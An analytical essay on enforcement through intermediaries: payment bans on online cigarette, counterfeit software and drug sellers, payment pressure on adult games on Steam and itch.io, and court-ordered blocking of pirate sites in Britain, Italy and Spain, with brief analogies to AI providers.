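In March 2005 the major card companies and PayPal made a voluntary agreement with state attorneys general and the federal agency that polices tobacco smuggling. According to Internet News' *Payments to Cigarette Sites Up in Smoke*, the companies would ban the use of their services for illegal online cigarette sales and act against sellers the authorities identified. The agency believed nearly all cigarette websites were breaking federal law. If so, the card companies could cut off almost any of them with little risk of harming a lawful business. Later that year the large private delivery companies agreed to stop carrying cigarettes to consumers.

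Ribisl and colleagues searched for English-language cigarette websites every January and recorded the payment and delivery methods each one offered. The table compares the sites they found shortly before the agreements with those found afterwards.

| | January 2005 | January 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendors found | 664 | 762 |
| Accepted cards or PayPal | 99.2% | 37.4% |
| Accepted cheques or money orders | 36.4% | 78.3% |
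| Shipped by UPS, FedEx or DHL | 32.2% | 5.6% |
| Shipped by the US Postal Service | 83.5% | 92.7% |

Sellers moved to payment and delivery methods that the agreements did not cover. Cheques and the Postal Service were unrestricted, so a buyer willing to wait could still post a cheque and receive cigarettes by mail. The most popular sites were less likely than the rest to drop card payment, and 61.1 percent of those still in business continued to advertise it. The researchers recorded what the sites advertised, so some may have displayed a card logo without being able to take a payment.

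The inconvenience seems to have deterred many buyers. Ribisl and colleagues obtained estimates of monthly visitors to the 50 sites that were most popular in January 2005, and adjusted them for the growth of the internet. Traffic had been steady in the year before the card agreement, and average traffic afterwards was 3.5 times lower. Traffic fell by about 16 percent a month between the card agreement and the delivery agreement, from a predicted 36,000 visitors per site to 11,000. After the delivery companies joined, it fell more slowly, to about 8,000. Nearly all the sites lost visitors, including those that stayed open, so a few closures cannot explain the result.

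Yet the number of vendors rose at first. Although 57.9 percent of those operating in January 2005 had closed a year later, even more new ones had opened. The number had dropped to 497 by January 2007. The annual closure rate had already climbed from 31.1 to 45.0 percent before the agreements took effect, so they didn't cause all of the closures.

The study has no sales data, because the researchers could not afford to buy it. It also follows a fixed list of sites and so misses buyers who moved to new ones. The 50 sites had lost about 1.25 million visits a month by the time the delivery agreement began, but new sites could have made up the whole loss. The figures imply that about 480 of the vendors operating in January 2006 had not been on the previous year's list, and 2,600 visits a month to each, a small fraction of what a leading site once had, would have been enough. Sites chosen because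 they were popular in a particular month also tend to lose some visitors afterwards, regardless of the law.

The sudden fall in traffic right after the card agreement is good evidence that losing card payments hurt the established sellers. The later drop in vendor numbers suggests that new sites did not fully replace the old ones. But fewer sites could still have sold as many cigarettes, so the effect on sales remains unknown.

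### Closing the postal route

Congress addressed the largest gap in the agreements with the Prevent All Cigarette Trafficking (PACT) Act, which President Obama signed in March 2010. From June 29 that year, cigarettes could no longer be mailed in most circumstances, according to USPS's *PACT Act Field Information Kit* (2021). The Postal Service may not accept a package that it has reasonable cause to believe contains cigarettes. A rule in the Federal Register (2021) lists the exceptions, such as deliveries within Alaska or Hawaii, shipments between verified tobacco businesses, and up to ten small non-commercial parcels a month from an adult.

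The PACT Act also amended the *Jenkins Act* (1949) to make online sellers verify buyers' ages and pay the taxes of the state where the buyer lives. The US Attorney General must keep a list of sellers who do not comply and send it to delivery companies, which may not knowingly deliver cigarettes for anyone on it. The government is thus responsible for identifying wrongdoers, and a delivery company need not open packages or investigate whether a seller is using a false name. Before listing a seller, the Attorney General must try to give 14 days' notice with reasons, and must investigate any challenge within 30 days.

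Delivery companies that honoured their 2005 and 2006 agreements nationwide were exempt from these new duties. UPS lost its exemption by breaking its agreement with New York. It had promised that its drivers would look for signs of cigarettes, that it would audit suspicious shippers and drop those who broke the rules, and that it would pay $1,000 for each violation. In *New York v. United Parcel Service, Inc* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a finding that UPS had broken these promises and knowingly carried untaxed cigarettes from sellers on Native American reservations. Claims Journal (2019) reported that UPS had shipped hundreds of thousands of cartons and that the court reduced the amount it owed from $247 million to about $97.6 million. UPS did not reliably police its paying customers, even though it was a large company with a reputation to protect.

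Researchers tested the combined rules in early 2014 by having ten teenagers aged 14 to 17 try to buy cigarettes from 68 popular websites. *Cigarette sales to minors via the internet*, by Williams, Derrick and Phillips, reports that 32.4 percent of the attempts succeeded. Every delivery came from an overseas seller through the Postal Service, although the ban on mailing cigarettes applies to foreign parcels without exception. Payment problems, rather than age checks, caused all the failed orders.

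Payment was therefore a stronger barrier than either the postal ban or the age rules. The card companies did not cause every failed order, however, because some of the websites were fraudulent and made an estimated $7,000 in false charges on the study's cards. The test also shows that the trade had moved abroad, where sellers had little to fear from American courts. The law covered the whole American postal system, but postal workers were not stopping these sellers' parcels.

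Demand also moved to e-cigarettes. Between 2014 and 2017, the share of young people who usually bought tobacco or e-cigarettes online rose from 2.5 to 4.4 percent, according to *Price, convenience, the buying experience, and other motivations*. The growing popularity of e-cigarettes would probably have increased online sales whatever happened to cigarette websites. Congress extended the postal ban to e-cigarettes from October 2021, but test buyers in California still received flavoured tobacco products by post. In one set of 114 attempted purchases, the Postal Service carried 81 percent of the deliveries, according to TRDRP (2025), California's tobacco research programme.

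The extension also blocked some useful activity. Public health researchers wanted permission to mail e-cigarettes to their study participants. The Postal Service replied in the Federal Register rule that it had no power to allow this, because Congress had written the relevant exceptions for packs of 20 cigarettes.

### Complaints against software and drug sellers

Unlike Ribisl's group, McCoy and colleagues could follow individual bank accounts. Over about two years, they studied 40 affiliate programs, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. An affiliate program supplies the website, goods and payment system, and pays a commission on each sale to independent advertisers, many of them spammers. The researchers placed 676 orders with Visa cards, and 429 went through. The banks that had issued the cards then told them which acquiring bank and seller's account had received the money.

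Trademark owners were using the same technique. A software company would buy a counterfeit copy of its own program, trace the payment and complain to the card network, which told the acquiring bank to act. The test purchase cost a few tens of dollars. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared from the researchers' data within 30 days of the complaint.

Accounts can fall out of use for reasons other than a complaint, so McCoy and colleagues compared 48 disused accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from the same program.

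| Next purchase | No complaint (185) | Complaint, all (48) | Complaint, drugs (32) | Complaint, software (16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% | 78% | 50% |
| Did not succeed | 18% | 21% | 13% | 38% |

Overall, complaints made little difference to whether a seller could still take payments. Purchases failed 21 percent of the time after a complaint and 18 percent of the time without one. But complaints made a seller much more likely to need a new bank, which was often expensive because the revenue held at the old bank could exceed $1 million. Most drug sellers found another bank, and the main effect on them seems to have been the extra cost.

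Software sellers had much more trouble. From November 2011 one large manufacturer complained about every program selling its software, and complained again whenever a program obtained a new account. A bank that accepted such a program could expect a complaint, and possibly a fine, almost immediately, so even banks that specialised in risky businesses had no reason to accept one. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software, and a week later reported that all the programs had closed, although at least two survived.

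The campaign against pharmacies was less consistent. The trade was larger, more profitable and better organised, and the trademark owners did not pursue every program or every new account. A program called PharmCash, for example, lost accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia, opened new ones at the same two banks, lost those after further complaints, and moved to two banks in China. Complaints about some accounts raised the sellers' costs, but banks could still hope to earn high fees from customers who might never attract a complaint.

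Several things complicate the comparison. The software figures rest on only 16 accounts. One of the four banks that most software programs relied on collapsed in an unrelated financial crisis the month the complaints began, which made it harder to find new banks. Visa had also tightened its rules on high-risk sellers in 2011, so accounts without complaints were under pressure too, and the table may understate what card networks can achieve. Some purchases may have failed because the seller suspected a test, not because it had lost its bank. The forum messages and the programs' announcements to their own advertisers are evidence that the software campaign worked, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the complaints.

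McCoy and colleagues recorded whether sellers could take card payments, not how many people went on to use counterfeit software. Some buyers may have downloaded a free pirated copy instead. The spammers who had advertised the software could switch to another product, and the researchers' forum sources do not show how many did.

### How sellers adapted

Sellers first tried to avoid test purchases by investigators. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers or asked for identity documents, and one began to require a prescription for the first time. These checks reduced sales because they also drove away customers who had come for convenience. One advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of its orders were now going through.

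Other sellers took advantage of the rule that only a trademark's owner could complain. Two programs selling counterfeit software removed the complaining manufacturer's products, continued to sell counterfeits of other brands, and kept the banks that processed their card payments. Pharmacies began to replace branded drugs with generic equivalents because of the same rule.

Sellers also disguised their business. Card networks give each type of shop a code, and in 2010 nearly 90 percent of the pharmacies' transactions carried the right one. After Visa singled out pharmacies for closer scrutiny, the share carrying a false code, such as that of a grocery, rose to nearly 70 percent in the last months of the study. The rule made the card network's information less accurate. It also put the sellers' accounts at greater risk of closure, because many banks close an account as soon as they learn of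 false coding, without waiting for a trademark owner to complain.

By 2016, middlemen had made a business of obtaining card-processing accounts for sellers of counterfeit goods, and they shared lists of suspected test buyers (McCoy, 2016, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*). In *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, an APWG release about a later study, McCoy said these middlemen were skilled at setting up shell companies. He still considered payments the best target, because a false company and a bank account cost far more to replace than a website. The middlemen made sellers harder to stop and took a share of their revenue.

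Some of the software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin instead of cards, by all accounts without success. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) tested the value of convenient payment in another illegal trade, "booters", which are websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a fee. In 2014 the researchers reported booters' accounts to PayPal, which froze them and looked for other accounts. Among 23 services, the average life of a PayPal account fell from about eight days to three, and PayPal was unavailable 63 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. Seven services closed, and most of the others added another way to pay, such as Bitcoin.

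Many booters kept opening PayPal accounts even though they repeatedly lost the money in them, so Bitcoin probably served their customers less well. However, the study had no comparison group, and some of the seven might have closed anyway. PayPal acted against booters again in 2017, and their revenue dropped significantly, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). Such services were still operating nearly a decade after the first intervention, so payment pressure seems to have reduced the trade without ending it.

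The same paper describes a cheaper measure that did not rely on a gatekeeper refusing service. British authorities spent a few thousand pounds on online adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to increase. Booters' customers were apparently easier to deter than their operators. An AI provider or a government might likewise sometimes prevent more misuse by warning casual misusers than by closing their accounts.

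### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

Almost every seller in these campaigns was breaking the law. That was not true in July 2025, when payment companies pressured two shops for computer games, Steam and Itch.io. Valve's Steam is the dominant shop for PC games, and Itch.io is a much smaller site where students and independent developers publish their work. The AI model-sharing site Civitai lost its card processing the same year.

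On July 11 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against pornography, sent an open letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop processing payments for gaming platforms that hosted games with themes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The group said Steam and Itch.io hosted hundreds of rape and incest games. It based this claim on labels that users had attached to the games, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. 404 Media asked the organisations that co-signed the letter whether they had tried to verify the claim, and received no reply.

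Four days later Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content" and told developers to comply with the standards of payment processors and financial institutions. It reportedly removed hundreds of games (PinkNews, *Why are Visa and Mastercard banning ‘adult’ purchases*, 2025). Later that month Itch.io hid its adult games from search results and removed some altogether. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, said the site had to act quickly to protect its ability to take payments (GosuGamers, *Itch.io follows Steam in removing adult games amid pressure from payment processors*). The site apologised for making the change so abruptly.

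*We're all adults here* (2025), a post on the personal blog hey.paris, put the number of games that itch.io hid at more than 17,000. If that is right, the great majority cannot have been the kind of game described in the letter. Even if as many as 1,000 of them had themes of rape, incest or child abuse, itch.io would have hidden 16 other games for each of those. Some of the hidden games were not sexual at all. A teacher of game design at New York University said in 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* that the search ban caught every game that its creator or a moderator had marked as sensitive, including games about difficult subjects.

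Even the games that the campaign objected to were mostly lawful where the two shops operate. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* notes that the content might be illegal in some countries but was fully legal in the United States. By the standard of US law, nearly everything the shops removed or hid was over-blocking. People who think such games do harm would count some of the removals as a benefit, but they would have to weigh that against the removal or hiding of thousands of games that nobody had complained about.

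By August 1 itch.io was restoring free adult games to its search results, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Developers who charged for theirs had to wait while the site looked for other payment processors. Corsetti (2025) noted in *Mastercard comments on Steam games ban* that Stripe, which the site already used, did not allow sales of any mature-themed games, videos or art.

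Mastercard denied that it was blocking lawful games. "We allow all lawful purchases on our network," it said, adding that it required shops to have controls against unlawful purchases, including illegal adult content. But Valve told Kotaku (2025) that Mastercard had refused to communicate with it directly and had instead spoken to payment processors and their acquiring banks. Valve said it told the processors that its policy was to distribute legal games, but they rejected this, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

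Both accounts could be true. Mastercard may never have asked anyone to remove a particular lawful game, and its rule about reputation could still have given processors a reason to insist on removal. The acquiring bank risks a fine if it interprets such a rule too loosely, and the processor risks losing its bank. Like Hamdani's web host, each earns so little from a lawful sale that it loses little by refusing it. Itch.io then had to apply an unclear standard to thousands of games at short notice with few staff, and the quickest safe option was to hide everything that might offend.

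Sellers targeted in the earlier campaigns had protections that the game developers lacked. A trademark owner had to identify a particular seller and make a test purchase before a bank closed the account. The federal cigarette list gives sellers notice and a chance to object. In both cases, the question was whether the seller had broken a law. Collective Shout only had to persuade payment companies that their brands were at risk, without showing that any game was illegal.

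The game shops also complied much faster than the criminals had. Drug sellers used false codes to hide their business and moved from bank to bank for years. Steam changed its rules within four days of the letter, because a well-known company cannot disguise its business or risk losing card payments for all its other products. A payment company that threatens both kinds of seller will therefore get quicker compliance from the lawful one. Similarly, a hospital or security firm that loses access to an AI model will usually stop and appeal to the provider, while a fraudster will try another account.

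## Internet providers ordered to block pirate sites in Britain, Italy and Spain

A website that shows pirated films or football for free doesn't need a card network, but its viewers need an internet connection. Copyright owners have therefore persuaded courts and lawmakers to make internet providers block pirate sites. (Whether a provider should also pay for its subscribers' copying is the separate issue in *Cox v. Sony*.) A few companies connect most households in a country, so a duty on them can reach nearly every viewer. In Britain, blocking led some viewers to switch to paid services once it covered enough sites. In Italy and Spain, it also cut off businesses and charities unrelated to piracy, and there is little evidence on whether piracy fell.

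### Blocking a domain or an address

To open a website, a browser first looks up the site's domain name, such as example.org, in a directory called the domain name system (DNS). The directory returns a number called an IP address, which identifies a computer on the internet. The browser then connects to that computer and sends it the name of the site.

An internet provider can interrupt this process in two places. With domain blocking, the provider's directory does not return the address of any site on a list. With IP-address blocking, the provider discards all traffic to the listed addresses.

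A viewer can get round a domain block by looking up the name in another company's directory, but not an address block. Address blocking also works against servers that feed piracy apps without using a domain name. For that reason, a 2023 discussion paper from the EU's intellectual property office described it as sometimes the only practical option, according to OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, a 2026 report by a non-profit that measures internet censorship.

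Blocking an address can cut off unrelated sites, because sites often share addresses. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, receives visitors to a great many sites at a small pool of addresses and uses the site name in each request to tell them apart. An address block ignores that name and cuts off every site at the address. Amazon mostly gives its hosting customers their own addresses, so blocking one usually affects few sites. OONI found 18,592 domains at a single address belonging to the website builder Squarespace.

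An AI provider that closes an application company's account to stop one fraudster likewise cuts off everyone else who uses the application.

### One site, then 19, then 53

British courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites since 2011. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) covers three rounds of blocking by six providers with 98 percent of the market. In 2012 the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site, with a reported 3.7 million users. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The blocks made the films harder to reach but did not remove them from the internet.

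The orders applied to almost everyone, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared frequent visitors to the blocked sites with people who had rarely visited them, for whom a block would change little. If the two groups' use of paid streaming had moved in parallel before the block, and the frequent visitors' use rose faster afterward, the block probably caused the difference.

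The data came from a company that pays people to let software record their browsing. For 2014, the researchers had monthly figures on 24,620 people, covering three months before the blocks and three months after. For the two earlier rounds, the company cited privacy and supplied only averages for ten groups of users, sorted by how often they had visited the blocked sites.

The table shows the results. Torrent sites help people copy files from one another's computers, while file hosts store the films themselves. A virtual private network (VPN) lets a user reach blocked sites through another country.

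| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites blocked | 1 | 19 | 53 |
| Visits to the blocked sites | Fell 80–95% | Fell 80–90% | Fell 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Rose at torrent sites | Fell at file hosts, but not at torrent sites | Fell |
| Visits to VPN sites | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting rise | Rose 8% | Rose 7–12% |

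The increases in paid viewing were small in absolute terms. In 2014 they were 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits a month for each person who had used a blocked site. Danaher and colleagues estimated that the 2014 blocks brought streaming services 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers in Britain, where Netflix alone gained 1.9 million between 2014 and 2015.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference between the rounds to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. Someone who could no longer open The Pirate Bay in 2012 probably already knew another torrent site. When dozens of popular sites are blocked together, the same person has to find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and risk downloading malicious software, so a paid subscription looks like less trouble.

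Visits to file hosts fell in 2013, but visits to torrent sites did not. If the large round of blocking had frightened people away from piracy in general, which is another possible explanation, both should have fallen. Some of the blocked sites had collected links to films on file hosts, so blocking them made those films harder to find, but not torrents. This fits well with the explanation that blocking works by making people search harder, although the researchers reached it by ruling out alternatives and did not observe anyone searching.

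The same explanation could account for why two earlier studies found little benefit from acting against a single site. Poort and colleagues studied a Dutch order to block The Pirate Bay and found no lasting fall in total piracy. Aguiar and colleagues studied the closure of Kino.to, a popular German site that linked to pirated films stored elsewhere. Its users went to other pirate sites, new link sites opened to replace it, and legal viewing did not increase.

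Closing Megaupload, by contrast, raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5 to 8.5 percent. The site stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files. A collection that large is expensive to replace, whereas anyone can rebuild a page of links in days. Acting against one supplier can therefore work if others cannot easily replace what it supplies.

Legal services also improved between the British rounds of blocking. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay block, so viewers in 2012 had less to switch to than viewers in 2014. Three rounds are too few to separate the effect of blocking more sites from the effect of better legal services.

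The 2012 block may also have reduced piracy more than the comparison suggests. In the group that had used The Pirate Bay most, average monthly visits to it fell from 231 to 12, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. These sites gained about one visit for every ten that The Pirate Bay lost. However, users may have downloaded more on each visit or found copies of The Pirate Bay that the researchers did not track. The block clearly failed to make them pay for films, but they may have watched fewer pirated ones.

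The results for 2013 and 2014 have weaknesses too. Under a stricter statistical test, a rise in paid viewing at least as large as the one in 2013 would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time if the blocks had no effect. Heavy users were already cutting down on other pirate sites before the 2014 blocks, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about how much of the later fall the blocks caused. They tracked viewing for only three months after each round of blocks, and viewers may have found new pirate sites later.

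The film industry has an interest in these findings. The research was part of a Carnegie Mellon University programme that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the Hollywood studios' trade body. The researchers state that they worked without outside oversight or editorial control. The 2012 result offers some reassurance because it is not very favourable to the studios.

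The study did not measure over-blocking, but it was probably modest because courts named particular sites that existed largely for piracy and the providers blocked them by domain.

The British experience suggests that a duty on the best-known AI services could deter casual misusers even if lesser-known ones remained available. But British viewers could watch the same films cheaply and legally, whereas someone who wants a fake nude image of a colleague has no lawful substitute and may be more willing to keep searching.

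### Italy's 30-minute deadline

Unlike a film, a football match loses most of its value when it ends, so a court order that takes months is of little use to a football league. In July 2023 Italy's parliament voted unanimously for a law that gives internet providers 30 minutes to block an address or domain after a copyright owner reports it. The communications regulator, AGCOM, runs the reporting platform, Piracy Shield.

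The platform works automatically. *90th Minute* explains that a copyright owner must submit evidence of the illegal stream, but that neither AGCOM nor the internet provider assesses it before the block takes effect. The platform stores the evidence in case someone needs it later.

Serious mistakes followed quickly. In February 2024 a copyright owner reported a Cloudflare address, and more than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy. On the evening of October 19 that year, another report named a Google domain that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both services stopped working in Italy for several hours. The Google mistake was a domain block, which is precise only when the domain belongs to a single service.

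Measuring the smaller mistakes was difficult because AGCOM does not publish the list of blocked sites and has reportedly refused requests for it. Sommese and colleagues, most of them at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, found a leaked list online. They checked it against AGCOM's page for looking up individual addresses and a similar page run by an Italian internet provider. Piracy Shield had blocked 10,918 addresses by June 4, 2025. On that date, 10,766 of those addresses and 18,849 domains were still blocked.

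The researchers then searched records of hundreds of millions of domains for unlisted ones that depended on something on the list. They found 7,114, of which 1,931 had a website that responded. They checked these by hand and classified 510 as unrelated to streaming and 617 as related. They could not classify the other 804, many of which showed only an error or a placeholder page.

The 510 unrelated sites included those of a car mechanic, a nunnery, an accountant and several shops. Blocks on 131 addresses accounted for 508 of them. Those addresses were about 1 percent of the addresses then blocked, so most address blocks caused no mistake that the researchers could confirm. But the count of 510 is a minimum, because it leaves out sites they could not classify and interruptions to email. Piracy Shield also blocked the address that Telecom Italia used to tell its customers that a site was blocked.

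Pirates also seem to have evaded blocks by changing addresses. Of 6,630 blocked domains whose history the researchers could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list. Piracy Shield had blocked no addresses in the newer IPv6 system, and 1,568 of the domains began using an IPv6 address after they were blocked. To reach these domains, a viewer would still need a directory that ignored the Italian list. The changes suggest evasion but don't prove it, because lawful sites also change addresses and the researchers did not check whether people were still watching the streams.

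AGCOM defended the system in its 2026 annual report to parliament. Over the year it had blocked 50,990 domains and 6,657 addresses that were illegally distributing live events, and had extended the platform from sport to other live broadcasts and to works such as newly released films. It had also begun working with Google, which now removes reported sites from its search results and public DNS directory.

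These figures show that copyright owners use the system heavily, but they do not measure how many viewers gave up on pirate sites, and the report does not estimate how much piracy fell. Frequent blocking could mean that pirates are losing their audience, or that they open new sites as fast as AGCOM blocks the old ones. A survey of viewing like the British one could help distinguish the two.

### Spain's match-day blocks

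In December 2024, the football league LaLiga and a television company belonging to the telecoms group Telefónica obtained a Spanish court order against pirate streams. It requires internet providers to block addresses linked to the streams while matches are being played, according to Van der Sar in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. The blocks began in February 2025, and the following month LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, reportedly said that they covered about 3,000 addresses every weekend. The blocks resumed with the new season in 2026, according to Camiña (2026) in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*.

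To measure the damage, OONI used tests that volunteers in Spain ran on their own connections between January and June 2026. It normally counted an address as blocked if more than 90 percent of attempts to reach it from a Spanish network failed within an hour, while fewer than 1 percent failed from a computer in Frankfurt. It then looked up 9.2 million popular domains to see which depended on the blocked addresses.

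OONI found that 554,507 domains, about 6 percent of those it looked up, depended at some point on an address that Spanish providers were blocking. These included the pirate sites LaLiga was trying to stop, but also sites belonging to Amnesty International, UNICEF, the Australian Senate and Australia's register for people who want to exclude themselves from gambling.

Most of the damage came from blocking very few addresses. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses in an hour was enough to affect more than 400,000 domains. Cloudflare's main network carried 90 percent of the affected domains.

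Over the six months, OONI identified 7,441 affected addresses. For 7,334 of them, it had evidence that one provider, Digi, was intercepting connections and presenting a false security certificate, the digital document meant to prove a site is genuine. Those addresses served only 10,759 domains. By implication, the other 107 addresses accounted for about 98 percent of the domains affected.

OONI probably missed some blocked addresses, because it could only detect those that volunteers happened to test. But a count of domains doesn't measure how many people in Spain tried to visit them. Few people there would need the Australian Senate's website during a football match, for example, but blocking can seriously harm a local business. According to *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026), Olivier Maras, a consultant in the small town of Pego, had lost 115 hours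 of access to his company because of the blocks.

LaLiga argues that piracy costs Spanish clubs a great deal of money. OONI cites a LaLiga estimate of €600–700 million a year, while Sommese and colleagues cite another LaLiga estimate of about €200 million. Even the lower figure could justify some inconvenience if the blocks recovered much of it. If they recovered a tenth, or €20 million a year, that would be €50 for each of 400,000 affected domains. Many of the domains' owners would lose less because they have few Spanish visitors, but a consultant who cannot work for 115 hours would lose far more.

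This calculation requires knowing how much piracy the blocks prevent. LaLiga, like AGCOM, publicises how much it has blocked. ADSLZone's *La piratería no entiende de fronteras y nuestra respuesta tampoco* (2026) reported that in December 2026 LaLiga announced the blocking of another 2,715 pirate domains. We can't tell from that number whether anybody stopped watching pirated content.

Viewers can avoid the blocks with a VPN, so LaLiga and Telefónica have tried to extend them to VPN companies. In February 2026 they reportedly obtained orders requiring NordVPN and Proton VPN to block 16 websites for users in Spain. Both companies said nobody had notified them of the proceedings before the orders became public. Italy had already extended its blocking duty to VPN and DNS companies in October 2024. Wider coverage makes evasion harder, but it also makes a mistaken report more harmful, because a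 lawful site's visitors lose their other ways of reaching it.

### Speed and precision

Thirty minutes leaves little time for a person to investigate a report. France introduced a system in 2022 that allowed more time. A regulator verified the copyright owner's evidence before internet providers acted. Each block also lasted a fixed period, and Sommese and colleagues suggest this is probably why complaints about lawful sites being blocked were limited. France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking.

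A short deadline doesn't have to lead to mistakes on the scale seen in Spain. The paper from the EU's intellectual property office recommended not blocking addresses known to be used for shared hosting. A regulator could list these addresses in advance, and a computer could check each report against the list in seconds. In Spain, leaving out the 107 most damaging addresses would have spared nearly all the affected domains.

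Pirates would then have a reason to move to the excluded addresses. An exclusion list therefore works much better if the company that runs the shared addresses is willing to act against individual pirate sites. Cloudflare could stop serving one pirate site without affecting other sites at the same address, because it needs the name of the requested site to deliver the page.

In February 2025 AGCOM ordered Cloudflare either to stop answering DNS requests for reported domains and directing traffic to reported addresses, or to make the pirated material unavailable by other means, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Agcom*. Cloudflare refused, and on December 29 AGCOM fined it more than €14 million. One commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine.

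TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites* reported that Cloudflare had argued it would be "impossible" to filter its worldwide directory without making the service worse for everyone. AGCOM replied that a company with so much technical skill could block sites precisely and promptly, according to heise's *Cloudflare record fine*. Google had already begun applying the Italian list to its own public directory, so Cloudflare's technical argument is hard to accept in full.

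Cloudflare's objections to the procedure are more persuasive. Writing for the company in *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell complain that private companies decide what to block, that no judge reviews the decision first, and that website owners cannot object until their sites have been blocked. They add that the European Commission criticised the lack of oversight in June 2025. They also say the law caps such fines at 2 percent of a company's Italian revenue, or about €140,000 in this case, but AGCOM used worldwide revenue instead.

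Cloudflare appealed in March 2026. The administrative court for the Lazio region rejected its challenges to both Piracy Shield and the fine, and Cloudflare said it would appeal again, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance* reported AGCOM's observation that a very large share of the blocked sites used Cloudflare's services. Kraakman's theory requires a gatekeeper willing to act, but Cloudflare, the company best able to separate pirate sites from lawful ones, has resisted the duty for more than a year.

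### Expiry, appeals and the cost of mistakes

Spanish providers generally lift their blocks soon after the match ends. Italian blocks have no set end, even though a temporary block protects a match just as well as a permanent one. By June 2025 AGCOM had lifted only 152 of the 10,918 address blocks. It had removed more than half of the domain blocks, but Sommese and colleagues think this was largely to make room on the platform, which originally had a limit of 18,000 domains.

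Permanent blocks become less accurate over time because hosting companies reassign addresses to new customers. Only 51 percent of the blocked addresses still responded when the researchers tested them, which suggests that many pirates had left. The researchers also found 451 addresses that were still blocked even though someone had leased them after the block began. Blocks affected domains for an average of about 320 days.

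A Portuguese hosting company, for example, rented an IP address from the German firm Hetzner that Piracy Shield had blocked months earlier. Its customers' websites became unreachable from Italy, and the company noticed only when emails to and from Italian customers stopped. It asked Hetzner for a different address but did not learn that Piracy Shield was the cause until the researchers contacted it.

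AI companies could make the same kind of error if they permanently banned a phone number or an internet address, because the ban would also apply to the next person who received it. An expiry date would limit this harm, although a fraudster could wait for the ban to end.

A temporary block can still be imprecise, as Spain's experience shows. Temporary blocks also make appeals less useful, because a match ends long before a court can hear a complaint. RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, announced in May 2025 that it had challenged LaLiga's blocks in the Constitutional Court. In December 2026 the court declined to hear that challenge and a separate one by Cloudflare, without deciding whether the blocks were lawful, according to ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026).

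When Piracy Shield started, it had no procedure for lifting a block. Since October 2024, the owner of a blocked site has been able to ask AGCOM to remove the block by showing that the site is doing nothing illegal, subject to a five-day limit. But the owner has to know about the block first, and Prado notes in *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* that many find out only through customers' complaints or failed emails. AGCOM's lookup page helps someone who already suspects a block, but automatic notice to the hosting company would help many more.

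Mistaken blocks mostly harm parties other than those that requested them. Italian law makes the copyright owner responsible for the accuracy of a report, but a mechanic who does not know why his website has lost its Italian visitors is unlikely to claim compensation. Internet providers have to build and run the blocking systems without payment. According to *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos* (Bustos, 2026), Spain's government and judiciary have both declined responsibility for the harm to third parties.

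A football league that chooses which addresses to block gains from each pirate stream that stops and loses nothing when an unrelated business goes offline, so its incentives are much like those of Hamdani's web host.

The Next Web's *Spain’s LALIGA piracy blocks knocked out 500,000+ innocent websites* (2026) reports that European internet providers' associations want copyright owners to be liable for this damage. If LaLiga had to compensate Maras for every hour he could not work, it would have a financial reason to check, before asking for the block, whether his company shared an address with a pirate stream.

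## Cox v. Sony and liability for what customers do

European courts and regulators made internet providers block pirate sites. American record companies wanted providers to disconnect subscribers who copied music illegally, and they sued Cox Communications, which rarely did. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Cox. The ruling greatly reduces the risk that a company will have to pay for its customers' copyright infringement. It does not cover negligence, which families of shooting victims accuse OpenAI of.

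### 163,148 notices and 32 disconnections

Cox has about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, a firm whose software detects illegal copying and traces it to an IP address. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

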